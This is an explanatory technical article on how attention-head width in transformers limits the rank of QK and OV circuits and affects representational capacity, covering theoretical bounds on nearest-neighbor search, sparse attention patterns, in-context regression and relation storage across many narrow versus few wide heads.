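# Attention-Head Width, Representational Capacity and Interpretability in Transformers

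## What is the width of an attention head?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a long vector of numbers, and updates those vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Each layer has an attention part, in which tokens receive information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. The width of a head is the number of dimensions it uses to compare tokens and to carry information between them. It is also called head size or head dimension, and is usually written d_head.

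Designers choose the width before training begins. They usually also fix the combined width of the heads in a layer, so wider heads mean fewer of them. The width limits what a single head can represent. Its effect on what the whole model can do and how hard the model is to understand is less clear, and researchers have argued for both wide and narrow heads.

### One attention layer, step by step

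Write x_i for the vector of token i. It has d_model entries, and this number is the model width. Every head has three matrices that shorten the vector to d_head entries:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

These are the token's query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of token would be relevant to token i, the key encodes what kind of token i is, and the value holds the content that other tokens can receive from token i. Training sets the matrices, and nobody assigns these roles by hand.

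The head then scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of q_i and k_j and dividing it by √d_head. The softmax function turns the scores of token i into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the scores for the token "it" are 2 for "cat", 1 for "mat" and 0 for "sat", the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table of weights, with one row per token, is the head's attention pattern. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask sets all weights on later tokens to zero. Finally, the head averages the value vectors using these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, expands the average back to d_model entries.

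Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the computation up to the averaging step as one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d_k is the width of the queries and keys. The paper allows a different width d_v for the values, but its models use d_k = d_v, and d_head denotes that shared width here.

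The division by √d_k matters when comparing heads of different widths. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so its standard deviation is 8 at width 64 and 16 at width 256. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients, which the model learns from, are extremely small. The division prevents greater width alone from causing this problem.

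What remains is to combine the heads. The 2017 paper joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the joined vector by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that one can cut this matrix into a block for each head, and that the product then becomes a plain sum:

new x_i = x_i + Σ_h W_O^h (Σ_j A_ij^h v_j^h)

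A^h is the attention pattern of head h. The formula leaves out normalization steps that rescale the vectors. Each head adds its own term to the token's vector, and no head depends on the result of another head in the same layer, so it makes sense to ask what one head can represent.

### The QK and OV circuits

Substitute the definitions of query and key into the score, and both vectors drop out:

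q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

The query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. This d_model × d_model matrix is the head's QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices also act only through their product, W_OV = W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the attended token. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes the distinction as *where* information comes from and *what* information moves. Elhage and colleagues observed that a head's output becomes a linear function of the token vectors if its attention patterns are held fixed, so the two circuits are separable in a strong sense.

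Head width limits the rank of W_QK and W_OV. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and the rank of a product is never larger than the rank of either factor. W_Q and W_K each have d_head rows, so their ranks, and therefore the rank of W_QK, are at most d_head. The same limit applies to W_OV, because W_V has d_head rows and W_O has d_head columns.

For example, in a model of width 3, a head of width 1 with W_Q = (1, 0, 0) and W_K = (0, 1, 0) computes a score equal to the first entry of x_i times the second entry of x_j. No other entry affects the score. A head of width 2 can add one more such product. A head of width 3 can produce every possible 3 × 3 table of interactions between entries, so extra width would be redundant.

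The restriction is severe at realistic sizes. In a model of width 4,096, a head's QK circuit is a matrix with about 16.8 million entries, but if the head has width 128, that matrix is a sum of only 128 products of the kind just described. At least 3,968 independent directions in the attended token's vector have no effect on the score. Everything the head adds to any token through its OV circuit lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. GPT-2 small, which is used in much interpretability research, has a model width of 768 and heads of width 64, so each head reads and writes at most a twelfth of the available dimensions.

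A trained head may use fewer directions than its width allows. The ceiling on rank applies to the scores before the softmax, which is nonlinear and can turn a low-rank table of scores into an attention pattern of higher rank. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. The QK circuit then varies with the distance between two tokens, but its rank is still at most d_head at every distance.

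### The same parameters, divided three ways

Suppose a layer has a model width of 4,096, and its width budget, the number of heads times the head width d_head, is also 4,096. Each head has four matrices with 4,096 × d_head entries each, so the layer has 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 67,108,864 attention parameters, regardless of how many heads share the budget.

| Head count | Head width | Parameters per layer | Parameters per head | Rank ceiling per circuit | Attention patterns per layer |
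|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 67.1 million | 4.2 million | 256 | 16 |
| 32 | 128 | 67.1 million | 2.1 million | 128 | 32 |
| 64 | 64 | 67.1 million | 1.0 million | 64 | 64 |

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, also note that dividing a fixed width budget differently leaves the parameter count, the computation and the memory for stored keys and values essentially the same. In the example, every division stores 8,192 numbers per token and layer. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which a group of heads shares key and value matrices. With four heads to a group, the layer in the example would have about 41.9 million attention parameters, again the same in all three rows.

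So the designer trades rank per head against the number of separate attention patterns, and more rank cannot always replace an extra pattern. Elhage and colleagues found an example in small models with a single attention layer, where some heads had learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", such a head attends back to "keep" and makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely as the next word. The content that the OV circuit copies depends only on the attended token, "keep", and not on the token that attends to it, so a head that supports both phrases must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is true for OV circuits of any rank, so widening the head does not help. Two heads could avoid the error, with one attending from "in" and promoting "mind" and the other attending from "at" and promoting "bay".

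Dividing attention into heads matters only because each head has its own softmax or some other nonlinear step. Adler (2025) notes in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* that if a layer added up the raw scores of its heads, many narrow heads would be equivalent to one wide head with the same total width.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Wider heads are better" can mean two things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

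In a *fixed-count comparison*, the number of heads stays the same and each head becomes wider. Going from 32 heads of width 128 to 32 heads of width 256 doubles the width budget to 8,192 and the attention parameters to about 134 million. Each head can then have a higher rank, and the layer still computes 32 attention patterns. If the larger model does better, the reason may be that it has more parameters, regardless of how they are arranged.

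In a *fixed-budget comparison*, the number of heads falls as their width rises, as in the table. The parameter count stays the same, so it cannot explain a difference in results. But width and head count both change, so any gain from wider heads is the benefit of higher rank minus the loss from having fewer attention patterns.

Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads of width 64 at a model width of 512, so that the total computation would be close to that of a single head of full width. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) found that nearly every later transformer kept the rule that head count times head width equals model width, and that the exceptions departed from it by at most a factor of two. They also found that common software libraries build the rule in, but they knew of no prior reason or experimental evidence for favoring it over other rules.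 Most designers have kept the head width at 64 or 128 and added heads as models grew.

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proposed choosing head width independently of head count and model width instead of following the rule. At a given model width, this is a fixed-count change and adds parameters. They offset this by making the model narrower, so some of their experiments match total parameters but differ in head width, head count and model width. Neither of the two comparisons describes these results exactly, so they need careful reading.

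### Three senses of capacity

Claims about width are usually claims about capacity, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

One question, studied by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, concerns attention patterns. Given a particular text of n tokens and any desired n × n table of attention weights, are there query and key matrices that make a head produce that table? For this question, it is natural to compare head width with n, the length of the text.

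Another concerns functions, where the weights stay fixed while the input varies, and the layer must give the right output on all inputs, or nearly right on average. Amsel and colleagues study the nearest-neighbor function, which takes a set of points on a sphere and one further point, and returns the member of the set closest to that point. This is a simplified form of searching a text for the passage that best matches a query. They ask how many heads of a given rank a layer needs to approximate the function to a given accuracy, in terms of the points' dimension.

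Capacity can also mean the number of stored relations. A model may have to store many pairs, such as "Knesset" and "Israel", that follow from no general rule. Adler represents these relations as a directed graph, with items as points and relations as arrows. Given any selection of the items as context, the layer must find all the arrows among them. He asks how large the total key width (the number of heads times the width of each head's keys) must be for a given number of relations and a given model width.

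A head or layer can have capacity in one of these senses and lack it in another. A head may be able to produce any pattern on one short text when its weights are chosen for that text, yet have no single setting of weights that computes a useful function on all texts. Likewise, a layer might store thousands of arbitrary pairs and still be unable to find nearest neighbors. Amsel and colleagues cite a result in which the number of input–output pairs a layer can memorize depends on the product of head count and rank, so narrower heads lose nothing if there are proportionally more of them. Their own work on the nearest-neighbor function treats rank as a separate resource. The two results are compatible because the first concerns memorizing pairs and the second concerns computing a particular function.

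### What heads do, and how researchers test it

Capacity is about what a head could do. For what trained heads actually do, a few more terms are necessary.

A *polysemantic head* performs two or more unrelated functions in different contexts. For example, a head might match brackets in code and link surnames to first names in news reports. The term comes from research on single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts.

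*Superposition* is the storage of more features than there are dimensions or units. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks, including one trained to represent five features in two dimensions. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because most of the potential interference then never occurs (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Attention superposition* is the spreading of one attention function over several heads that also serve other functions.

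The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation of it. A model may represent fewer features than it has dimensions and still spread each feature over several units. Every unit then looks polysemantic even though there is no superposition, and a suitable rotation of the coordinates would separate the features. The distinction matters for attention heads because extra width might reduce the mixing if a shortage of dimensions causes it, but might do nothing if the cause lies elsewhere.

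Researchers use *ablation* to find out what a head contributes to the model. They replace the head's output with zero or an average, usually only for the length of a test, and see what the model loses. *Pruning* removes heads permanently, with or without further training, usually to make the model smaller or faster.

### Few wide heads or many narrow ones

The argument for wider heads starts from the rank ceiling. Bhojanapalli and colleagues argue that the customary rule makes heads too narrow, which has forced designers to build wider models than they would otherwise need. Amsel and colleagues claim that for some functions, no reasonable number of narrow heads in a single layer can replace one full-width head. Tokui and colleagues compared models on a fixed budget and report that those with fewer, wider heads are better at retrieving information from long texts, while performance on short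 texts hardly changes.

In the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues argued that several heads let a model attend to different kinds of information at different positions, which the averaging in a single head inhibits. Adler gives another reason to use many heads, which applies even if each token needs to attend to only one other token. He argues that when a layer has to store many relations among compressed token vectors, relations within the same head interfere with each other, and dividing a fixed total key width among many small heads lets the layer store more relations.

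Researchers disagree about whether narrow heads are easier to interpret. A narrow head has fewer dimensions to examine and perhaps less room for unrelated functions, which would make it easier to understand. But a layer of narrow heads has more heads, and a researcher who studies each one separately may miss a function that is spread across several.

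## Can many narrow heads do what one wide head does?

The rank ceiling applies to each head separately, so a layer of many narrow heads might still match a layer with one wide head, depending on the task. If each token only has to attend to a few others that stand out clearly, a narrow head is enough. But for at least one simple search task, a single layer would need an enormous number of narrow heads to do what one wide head can.

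### The patterns one head can produce

Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that on a text of n tokens, a head of width n or more can produce any table of positive attention weights exactly if the token vectors are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others). On some texts, there are tables that a head narrower than n cannot produce.

The proof is a construction. Put the token vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X. Because they are linearly independent, there is a matrix X† with X†X = I, and multiplying by it turns the vector of token i into a list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. In effect, it strips away the content and leaves only the token's place in the text. Now let the head's matrices be W_Q = B_Q X† and W_K = B_K X†. The table of scores becomes

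scores = B_Qᵀ B_K / √d_head

and no longer depends on X at all. If d_head is at least n, suitable choices of B_Q and B_K produce any n × n table, so choose the logarithms of the desired weights. A token that should give weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gets scores of −0.29 and −1.39. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which brings back the weights, and its division changes nothing because they already sum to one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues state the result for a head as wide as the model, but the same steps work for any head width from n upward.

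A small counterexample proves the other half of the theorem. The model and the head both have width 1, and the text has two tokens with the vectors 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights are, so its scores for both tokens are 0 and its attention is split evenly between them. No choice of weights can produce an attention pattern in which the second token has 0.75 on the first token and 0.25 on itself.

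A narrow head also fails in a wide model with no zero vectors. Suppose three tokens have linearly independent vectors and the head has width 1, so every query and key is a single number. A token with a positive query gives the most weight to the largest key, and a token with a negative query gives the most weight to the smallest. The token with the middle key never gets the most weight, so the head cannot make each token attend mainly to itself.

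Under the customary rule, head width falls below the text's length in tokens, n, once there are more than d_model / n heads. For BERT-large, an early language model of width 1,024 trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens, the threshold is 8 heads, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that its accuracy falls with more than 8. By this standard, the heads in current models look much too narrow, since a width of 128 is too small for any text longer than 128 tokens.

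The theorem is a demanding standard, though, because it covers every possible table, including many that no useful model would need. It also allows different weights for each text. In *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) object that the theorem implies nothing about which functions narrow heads can compute or how the number of heads affects this.

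### Sparse patterns need far less width

In trained models, most tokens attend to only a few others, and which ones they attend to changes with the text. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) therefore asked, in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, whether a head with fixed weights can produce every sparse pattern, given the right input for each. They proved that it can, and that the width required grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

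A simple scheme with random labels (not the one in their proof) shows why so little width is enough. Each token has a label of 64 entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A token's key is its own label, and its query is the label of the token it should attend to. The product of a label with itself is exactly 64. The product of two different labels is a sum of 64 independent terms of +1 or −1, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation √64 = 8. After the usual division by √64, the right token scores 8, while the others average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the right token gets about 64% of the attention weight. If the queries are multiplied by 2, it gets about 99.9%.

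The width grows with the logarithm of the text's length because two random labels rarely resemble each other. For labels of length r, the chance that two of them have a product above r/2 is at most e^(−r/8). A text of n tokens has fewer than n² pairs, so once r exceeds 16 ln n, some set of labels has no pair whose product reaches r/2. A width of 111 is therefore enough for 1,000 tokens, and 222 is enough for a million. Each doubling of the text's length adds about 11 dimensions.

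With unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions are enough when each token attends to just one other. The keys can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each query pointing at the key it needs. But with 1,000 tokens, neighboring keys are so close together that the product of the query and key lengths would have to reach several hundred thousand for the softmax to put most of its weight on the right key. Extra width lets the keys sit far enough apart that vectors of ordinary length work.

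Attending to several tokens at once is harder because summing their labels in the query increases the noise. With four labels, the query's product with each of the right tokens still averages 64, but its product with an unrelated token has a standard deviation of 16 instead of 8.

The theorem of Likhosherstov and colleagues covers tables with at most k nonzero weights in each row and column. It guarantees that a token meant to get no weight receives less than a chosen fraction of the weight of any token meant to get some, and that the ratios between the nonzero weights are correct to within a chosen factor. For fixed precision, a width that grows with k² times the logarithm of the length is sufficient. The result also holds for models that generate text from left to right. In the proof, they write down a table of the scores they want, factor it into queries and keys with n dimensions each,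 and project these vectors at random into a much smaller space. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, guarantees that this approximately preserves the dot products.

They also ran simulations for texts of 512 to 3,072 tokens, with one or two nonzero weights per row. In all twelve settings, the smallest width that worked grew logarithmically. The theorem's formula greatly overestimates the width needed. For 512 tokens that each attend to one other, a width of 300 was enough in one of the simulations, while the formula gives about 3,400, more than the length of the text. The QK circuit in that simulation has a rank of at most 150, because the construction keeps queries and keys in separate halves of the token vector.

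So a long text does not by itself require a wide head. But these schemes work only if each token's vector contains the token's own label and the label of the token it should attend to, so an earlier part of the model must already have identified that second token. Often the head itself has to find the match by comparing the tokens' contents, and then a convenient set of labels may not exist.

### A search task that defeats narrow heads

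The nearest-neighbor function of Amsel and colleagues is a task of this kind. Here N is the number of candidate points, y is the query point, d is both the dimension of the points and the model width, r is the head width, and h is the number of heads.

One head of full width solves the task. For points on the unit sphere,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 x·y

so the closest candidate is the one with the largest dot product with y. Let the QK circuit be the identity matrix times a large number, and let the OV circuit be the identity matrix. The scores are then large multiples of the dot products, the softmax puts almost all its weight on the largest one, and the head copies that candidate to the output. This works for any number of candidates with the same weights. It takes full width because the identity matrix has rank d.

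Amsel and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error for narrower heads. Their proof needs only two candidates, x₁ and x₂, at right angles to each other and otherwise random. The error is the average squared distance between the layer's output and the correct point. For comparison, a layer that ignores y and always returns the midpoint of the two candidates has an error of 0.5.

| Regime | Conditions | Error is at least ε for every head count up to |
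|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | r ≤ d − 3 and ε ≤ c / (d + 1) | C · 2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r)) |
| High dimension | d ≥ 5 and ε ≥ c′ / (d − 2e²r) | ½ · (d / (2e(r + C′/ε)))^(C′/ε) |

The constants c, c′, C and C′ do not depend on d, r or h, and e is about 2.718. In the high-accuracy regime, the target error shrinks as the dimension grows, and the number of heads needed grows exponentially. For d = 64 and r = 8, the formula gives 2²⁸ (about 268 million) heads times the unknown constant C, while the customary rule gives eight. In the high-dimension regime, the target error stays fixed, and the number of heads must grow as a power of d/r, with a larger exponent for a smaller error. In their preprint, Amsel and colleagues also express this gap in parameter counts. The full-width solution needs on the order of d² parameters, and a layer of low-rank heads needs on the order of d^(1 + 1/ε).

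The bound covers heads that are much more flexible than real ones. A head in the proof can compute its attention weights using any function of y and an r-dimensional projection of the candidates, and its OV circuit can have full rank. This class includes heads with common positional encodings, such as rotary embeddings. A more complex scoring rule or a higher-rank OV circuit would therefore not help, because each head's attention weights would still depend on only r dimensions of the candidates.

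However, the theorem's bound is weak for moderately narrow heads. The exponent in the high-accuracy formula is negative when r is at least d/2, and the high-dimension formula gives less than one head once r exceeds about d/5.4. The theorem therefore does not rule out that two or three heads of half the full width could match one full-width head.

Amsel and colleagues prove a stronger separation for a more artificial target, which adds and subtracts 2d² + 1 nearest-neighbor functions, each with a different bias toward the first candidate. A layer with 2d² + 2 full-width heads can approximate this target to any accuracy if its scores include bias terms. With narrower heads, the error stays above 1/40 unless the head count or the size of the output weights is exponential in d − r. If d is large enough, this applies even to heads with 99% of the full width. The condition on the weights weakens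 the result. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that it can be removed, but they have not proved this.

### Why the number of heads grows so fast

With two candidates, the correct answer depends only on the sign of (x₁ − x₂)·y. The layer therefore has to reproduce a step function that jumps from −1 to 1 as this product crosses zero. Amsel and colleagues break the step function into components built from spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves on a circle. Harmonics of higher degree vary more quickly across the sphere, and a good part of the step function lies in the high degrees because of the jump. The task treats all directions alike, so the part that belongs to any one degree spreads evenly over all harmonics of that degree.

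A head of width r depends on the candidates through only r directions, and this limits how many harmonics it can contribute to. For degree ℓ, the limit is the binomial coefficient (r + ℓ choose ℓ). The counts for d = 64 and heads of width 8 look like this:

| Degree | Harmonics in 64 dimensions | Upper limit for one head of width 8 | Heads needed to cover all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 9 | at least 8 |
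| 3 | 45,696 | 165 | at least 277 |
| 5 | 10,378,368 | 1,287 | at least 8,064 |

Even degrees contribute nothing because the step function is odd. The customary eight heads of width 8 are just enough to cover degree 1. Reducing the error requires covering more degrees, and each further degree multiplies the number of heads needed.

Eight heads of width 8 can divide the 64 dimensions among them, and their scores would then sum to the exact dot product. But each head applies its own softmax before the layer combines their outputs. Each head therefore selects a candidate using only its own eight dimensions, and the layer can combine only these selections. This loses information the layer needs for this task, although separate softmax steps are an advantage in other tasks.

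The bound is roughly right for the narrowest heads. For width 1 and a fixed error ε, Amsel and colleagues show that the number of heads must exceed a multiple of d^(1/(4ε)), and that about d^(2/ε²) random heads are enough. These two bounds are far apart, so the exact number needed is unknown, but both are powers of d that rise steeply as ε falls.

### Does a second layer help?

A layer can only combine the candidates its heads select, but a second layer can count how many heads selected each one. Amsel and colleagues use this in a construction they call majority voting. Each head has width 1 and compares the two candidates with the query along a single random direction. In d dimensions, a head selects the correct candidate slightly more than half the time, by a margin proportional to 1/√d. When d is 64, it is correct about 53% of the time. With enough heads, the majority choice is almost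 always correct.

The second layer cannot count the picks directly, because the first layer passes on only a sum of the two candidates with unknown coefficients, and the candidates cannot be identified from that sum alone. Amsel and colleagues therefore attach two extra dimensions to each point as a label. The labels are summed along with the points, so the second layer can determine which candidate won and then retrieve its full vector. They proved that a constant times d³/ε² heads of width 1 are enough. This is far fewer than an exponential number, but it is still large. For d = 64, d³ is 262,144. At about 4d parameters per head, the total grows as d⁴, compared with d² for a single full-width head.

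The construction handles only two candidates. Amsel and colleagues think it extends to N candidates, but that the model would then have to grow with N, since even counting votes among N candidates seems to take resources proportional to N. A full-width head needs no such growth. They therefore conjecture (Conjecture 8 in the preprint, Conjecture 6 in the published version) that no transformer with a fixed number of layers, fixed weights and heads narrower than d can approximate the nearest-neighbor function for every N.

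The conjecture is open. If it is false, depth can make up for narrow heads, and head width does not determine what a deep transformer can represent. If it is true, no fixed number of layers can fully make up for narrow heads on this task, though a model of practical size might still do well up to the longest text anyone wants to use.

### Experiments on the search task

Amsel and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with feed-forward parts, normalization and one to five layers, on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. For each point, the model had to output the farthest point rather than the nearest, which would always be the point itself. They varied the head width and tried width budgets of 64 (which follows the customary rule), 512 and 4,096. For each setting, they usually kept the best of five runs.

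With one layer, only heads of the full width of 64 learned the task accurately. According to the preprint, even 128 heads of width 32 failed. The theorem does not cover this range, so the experiment suggests that the limitation extends beyond what has been proved. Narrower heads did better with more layers, but the best such model, with five layers of 128 heads of width 32, did no better than one layer with a single full-width head, despite having 64 times the width budget in every layer. Amsel and colleagues excluded five-layer models with the customary budget from this comparison because they were hard to train.

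The full-width models reached a low error, and in those with one layer, the trained QK circuits were almost exactly the identity matrix times a large negative number. This is the theoretical solution adapted to finding the farthest point, so gradient descent finds the construction without help.

Another experiment used two-layer models with the largest budget and varied the number of points. Full-width heads stayed accurate, while narrow heads got worse as the number of points rose. This fits the conjecture but cannot prove it for all transformers and all N.

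The evidence on majority voting is less consistent. In the preprint, Amsel and colleagues reported that attaching extra label dimensions greatly improved three-layer models with narrow heads. In the published version, they report that six learned dimensions helped only a little and that narrow heads remained at a disadvantage. They conclude that the construction is mainly of theoretical interest. Training may not find weights that solve a task even when such weights exist, so narrow heads may learn less than theorems show they can represent.

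### Learning a linear function from examples

Researchers chose the nearest-neighbor function to show the weakness of narrow heads, so a task devised for other reasons makes a fairer test. One such task is *in-context regression*, which many researchers use to study how models learn from examples in their input. A transformer reads a series of examples, each consisting of an input vector x and the number w·x, and has to predict the number for one further input. The vector w is new in every series, and the model never receives it directly.

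In the published version of their paper, Amsel and colleagues reran a well-known form of this experiment with 20-dimensional inputs and 12-layer transformers. They changed only the model width and head count in the code, and kept the customary rule that head width equals model width divided by head count, so the comparison has a fixed budget. At every model width they tested, one or two heads per layer gave much lower errors than 8 or 16. In a model of width 48, one or two heads have a width of 48 or 24, which is more than the inputs' 20 dimensions, while 8 or 16 heads have a width of only 6 or 3. The original experiment used 8 heads of width 32 in a model of width 256, but much smaller models also did well if their heads were wide enough.

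In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained 6-layer transformers with 8 heads per layer on inputs of various dimensions to find how wide the heads had to be. The models failed until the head width was nearly as large as the input dimension, and then became accurate. Because the head count was fixed, wider heads also meant a wider model with more parameters. But the position of this threshold suggests that head width made the difference, as does another comparison at constant model width. In a model of width 512, a single head of width 512 could learn the task, while 8 heads of width 64 could not.

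It makes sense that this task needs width. A natural way to solve it is to compare the new input with the earlier ones by their dot product, which again requires the identity matrix as the QK circuit. A head that drops some directions of the input loses information about w that it cannot recover from the other directions.

Kuang and colleagues also tested heads that have full rank but few parameters. They replaced the product of two thin matrices in the QK circuit with a Block Tensor-Train matrix, which is a product of block-diagonal matrices and fixed reorderings. In a model of width 256, the smallest version has 8,192 parameters per head, compared with 16,384 for a standard QK circuit with a head width of 32 and 65,536 for an unrestricted matrix. With 8 Block Tensor-Train heads per layer, a model of width 256 learned the task for which a standard model with one head needed a width of 512.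 The advantage remained when they compared models that used the same amount of computation. The handicap of having many heads on this task therefore comes from the lower rank of each head in the standard design, not from the number of heads.

### How far do these results reach?

All of these tasks need every direction of the input. In the proofs of Amsel and colleagues, the data are also rotationally symmetric, so no direction is more common or more important than another. They say that their argument depends on this symmetry and that it is unclear how to extend it to text, which consists of discrete tokens. But if the points in a nearest-neighbor search all lie in a 64-dimensional subspace, a head of width 64 can find the nearest one exactly, even in a model of width 4,096. So one should compare head width with the number of directions the task depends on, which may be much smaller than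 the model width.

The margin between candidates also matters, and it explains why a narrow head works well with random labels but not for nearest-neighbor search. Suppose a head of width 64 applies a random projection to random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions. In the search task, the query is unrelated to both candidates, and its dot products with them typically differ by only about 0.02. The projection changes this difference by about 0.2, so the head's choice is little better than a guess. If the query is instead nearly a copy of one candidate, the dot products differ by about 1, and an error of 0.2 doesn't change the choice. Finding an earlier mention of the same name is something like this easier problem, while choosing the best of several loosely related passages may be the harder one.

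It is hard to say which case is typical in language. Kuang and colleagues write that language modeling does not seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck, and they expect high rank to help more on scientific data, where inputs often have many independent dimensions. This is their impression from experiments that did not test the question directly. The lower bounds are best read as proof that narrow heads can be a serious limitation, and they don't show how often this happens in a language model.

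Depth is another reason for caution, because adding a second layer can completely change results about a single layer. In the induction heads task, for example, a model has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that came after it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) measures a transformer's size as the product of head count, model width and bits of numerical precision, and proves that a one-layer model has to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that solves the task. For the nearest-neighbor function with two candidates, a second layer removes the exponential size requirement through majority voting. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for deep models, such as current language models, which have dozens of layers.

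Head width is not the limiting factor in every task. Amsel and colleagues cite a function studied by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky for which the lower bound involves only the product of head width, head count and precision, so doubling the number of heads can make up for halving their width. For other tasks, even unlimited width cannot replace a second head. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026) study one such task in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, in which the model has to select an endpoint of an arrow in a directed graph. They prove that a single layer with one head and no feed-forward part cannot solve the task if the graph contains a cycle, however wide the head or precise its numbers. Two heads are enough for every graph, and the model width they need does not grow with the graph.

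*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) notes that this impossibility disappears if the model may give its answer at a different token. The same paper describes a simpler case, due to Viswanathan, in which the model reads two bits and has to report whether exactly one of them is 1. One head followed by a linear classifier cannot do this, but two heads can. In essence, one head detects whether both bits are 1, the other detects whether at least one is, and the difference between the two is the answer. The separate softmax steps that caused the difficulty in the nearest-neighbor task are useful here.

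## When do several narrow heads store more than one wide head?

The nearest-neighbor task requires no memorization, because one rule gives the right answer for every input. Other relations, such as the link between a parliament's name and its country, follow no rule, so a layer has to store each one in its weights. Several narrow heads can store more of these relations than one wide head with the same total width.

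### The graph-recovery task

Adler represents stored relations as a directed graph with m items and m′ arrows, where each item has a fixed vector with d_model entries. The layer must find the arrows among a selection of items, called the context. The weights depend on the graph but not on the context, so one setting of the weights has to work for all contexts.

His main model simplifies attention by removing the softmax. Each head computes the dot product of query and key for every pair of items. The layer takes the largest score any head gives a pair and outputs an arrow if that score exceeds a threshold. This maximum replaces the softmax as the nonlinear step that makes separate heads worthwhile. The model omits value vectors because the task only concerns where to attend.

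The budget is the total key width D_K = h·d_k, where h is the number of heads and d_k is the key width of each head. Holding D_K fixed while changing h compares several narrow heads with fewer wide ones at the same budget. Adler mostly studies permutation graphs, in which every item has one outgoing and one incoming arrow. Each item therefore has only one target to attend to, so any benefit of extra heads must come from something other than attending to several targets at once.

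### How much key width any layer needs

A counting argument gives a lower bound. The query and key matrices of all heads together contain 2 · d_model · D_K numbers. If each number holds b bits, the matrices and the threshold can produce at most 2^(b(2 d_model D_K + 1)) different graphs. The layer must be able to represent every graph with m′ arrows, so D_K has to be at least a constant times

(m′ / d_model) · log(m² / m′)

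Specifying one of the 512! permutations of 512 items takes about 3,875 bits. In a model of width 64, each unit of total key width, D_K, adds 128 numbers. If each number stores one bit, D_K must be at least about 30.

Adler proves the same bound for weights of unlimited precision, provided the weights and item vectors are bounded and a fixed margin separates the scores of present and absent arrows. The bound also holds with softmax. But it is the same for every division into heads, so it cannot explain why several heads would be better than one.

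### Why one large head collects more interference

The explanation is a construction that matches queries to keys by random labels, like the scheme for sparse attention patterns in the previous section. If the item vectors were all at right angles to each other, a single head of width proportional to log m could store the whole permutation.

When there are more items than dimensions, their vectors overlap. A head identifies a token's item by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the vector of each of the B items the head handles. The result is 1 for the right item. For each of the others, if the vectors are random, it is a positive or negative number of typical size 1/√d_model, which is 0.125 at model width 64.

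The query is therefore the right label plus a small amount of every other label in the head. Each entry of this contamination is a sum of about B random terms of size 1/√d_model, so its standard deviation is √(B/d_model). The key is contaminated in the same way. In the dot product, the two contaminations multiply, and each of the d_k entries adds a random term of size B/d_model. Over all entries, the noise is about

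N ≈ (B / d_model) · √(d_k log m)

The factor √(log m) covers the worst of the roughly m² pairs. The score of the correct target contains a signal of size d_k. Keeping the noise below a fixed fraction of the signal requires

d_k ≥ c · (B / d_model)² · log m

for some constant c. A head that serves twice as many items needs four times the width, because the noise doubles and extra width reduces it only by averaging. With m/B heads, the total key width is

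D_K = (m / B) · d_k ≥ c · (m B / d_model²) · log m

so halving the number of items per head also halves the total. A single head has B = m and needs c (m/d_model)² log m. With m/d_model heads that serve d_model items each, the total is only c (m/d_model) log m, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

For 512 items and model width 64, the requirements are as follows, in units of c log m:

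| Heads | Items per head | Width per head | Total key width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 256 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 128 | 4 | 16 |
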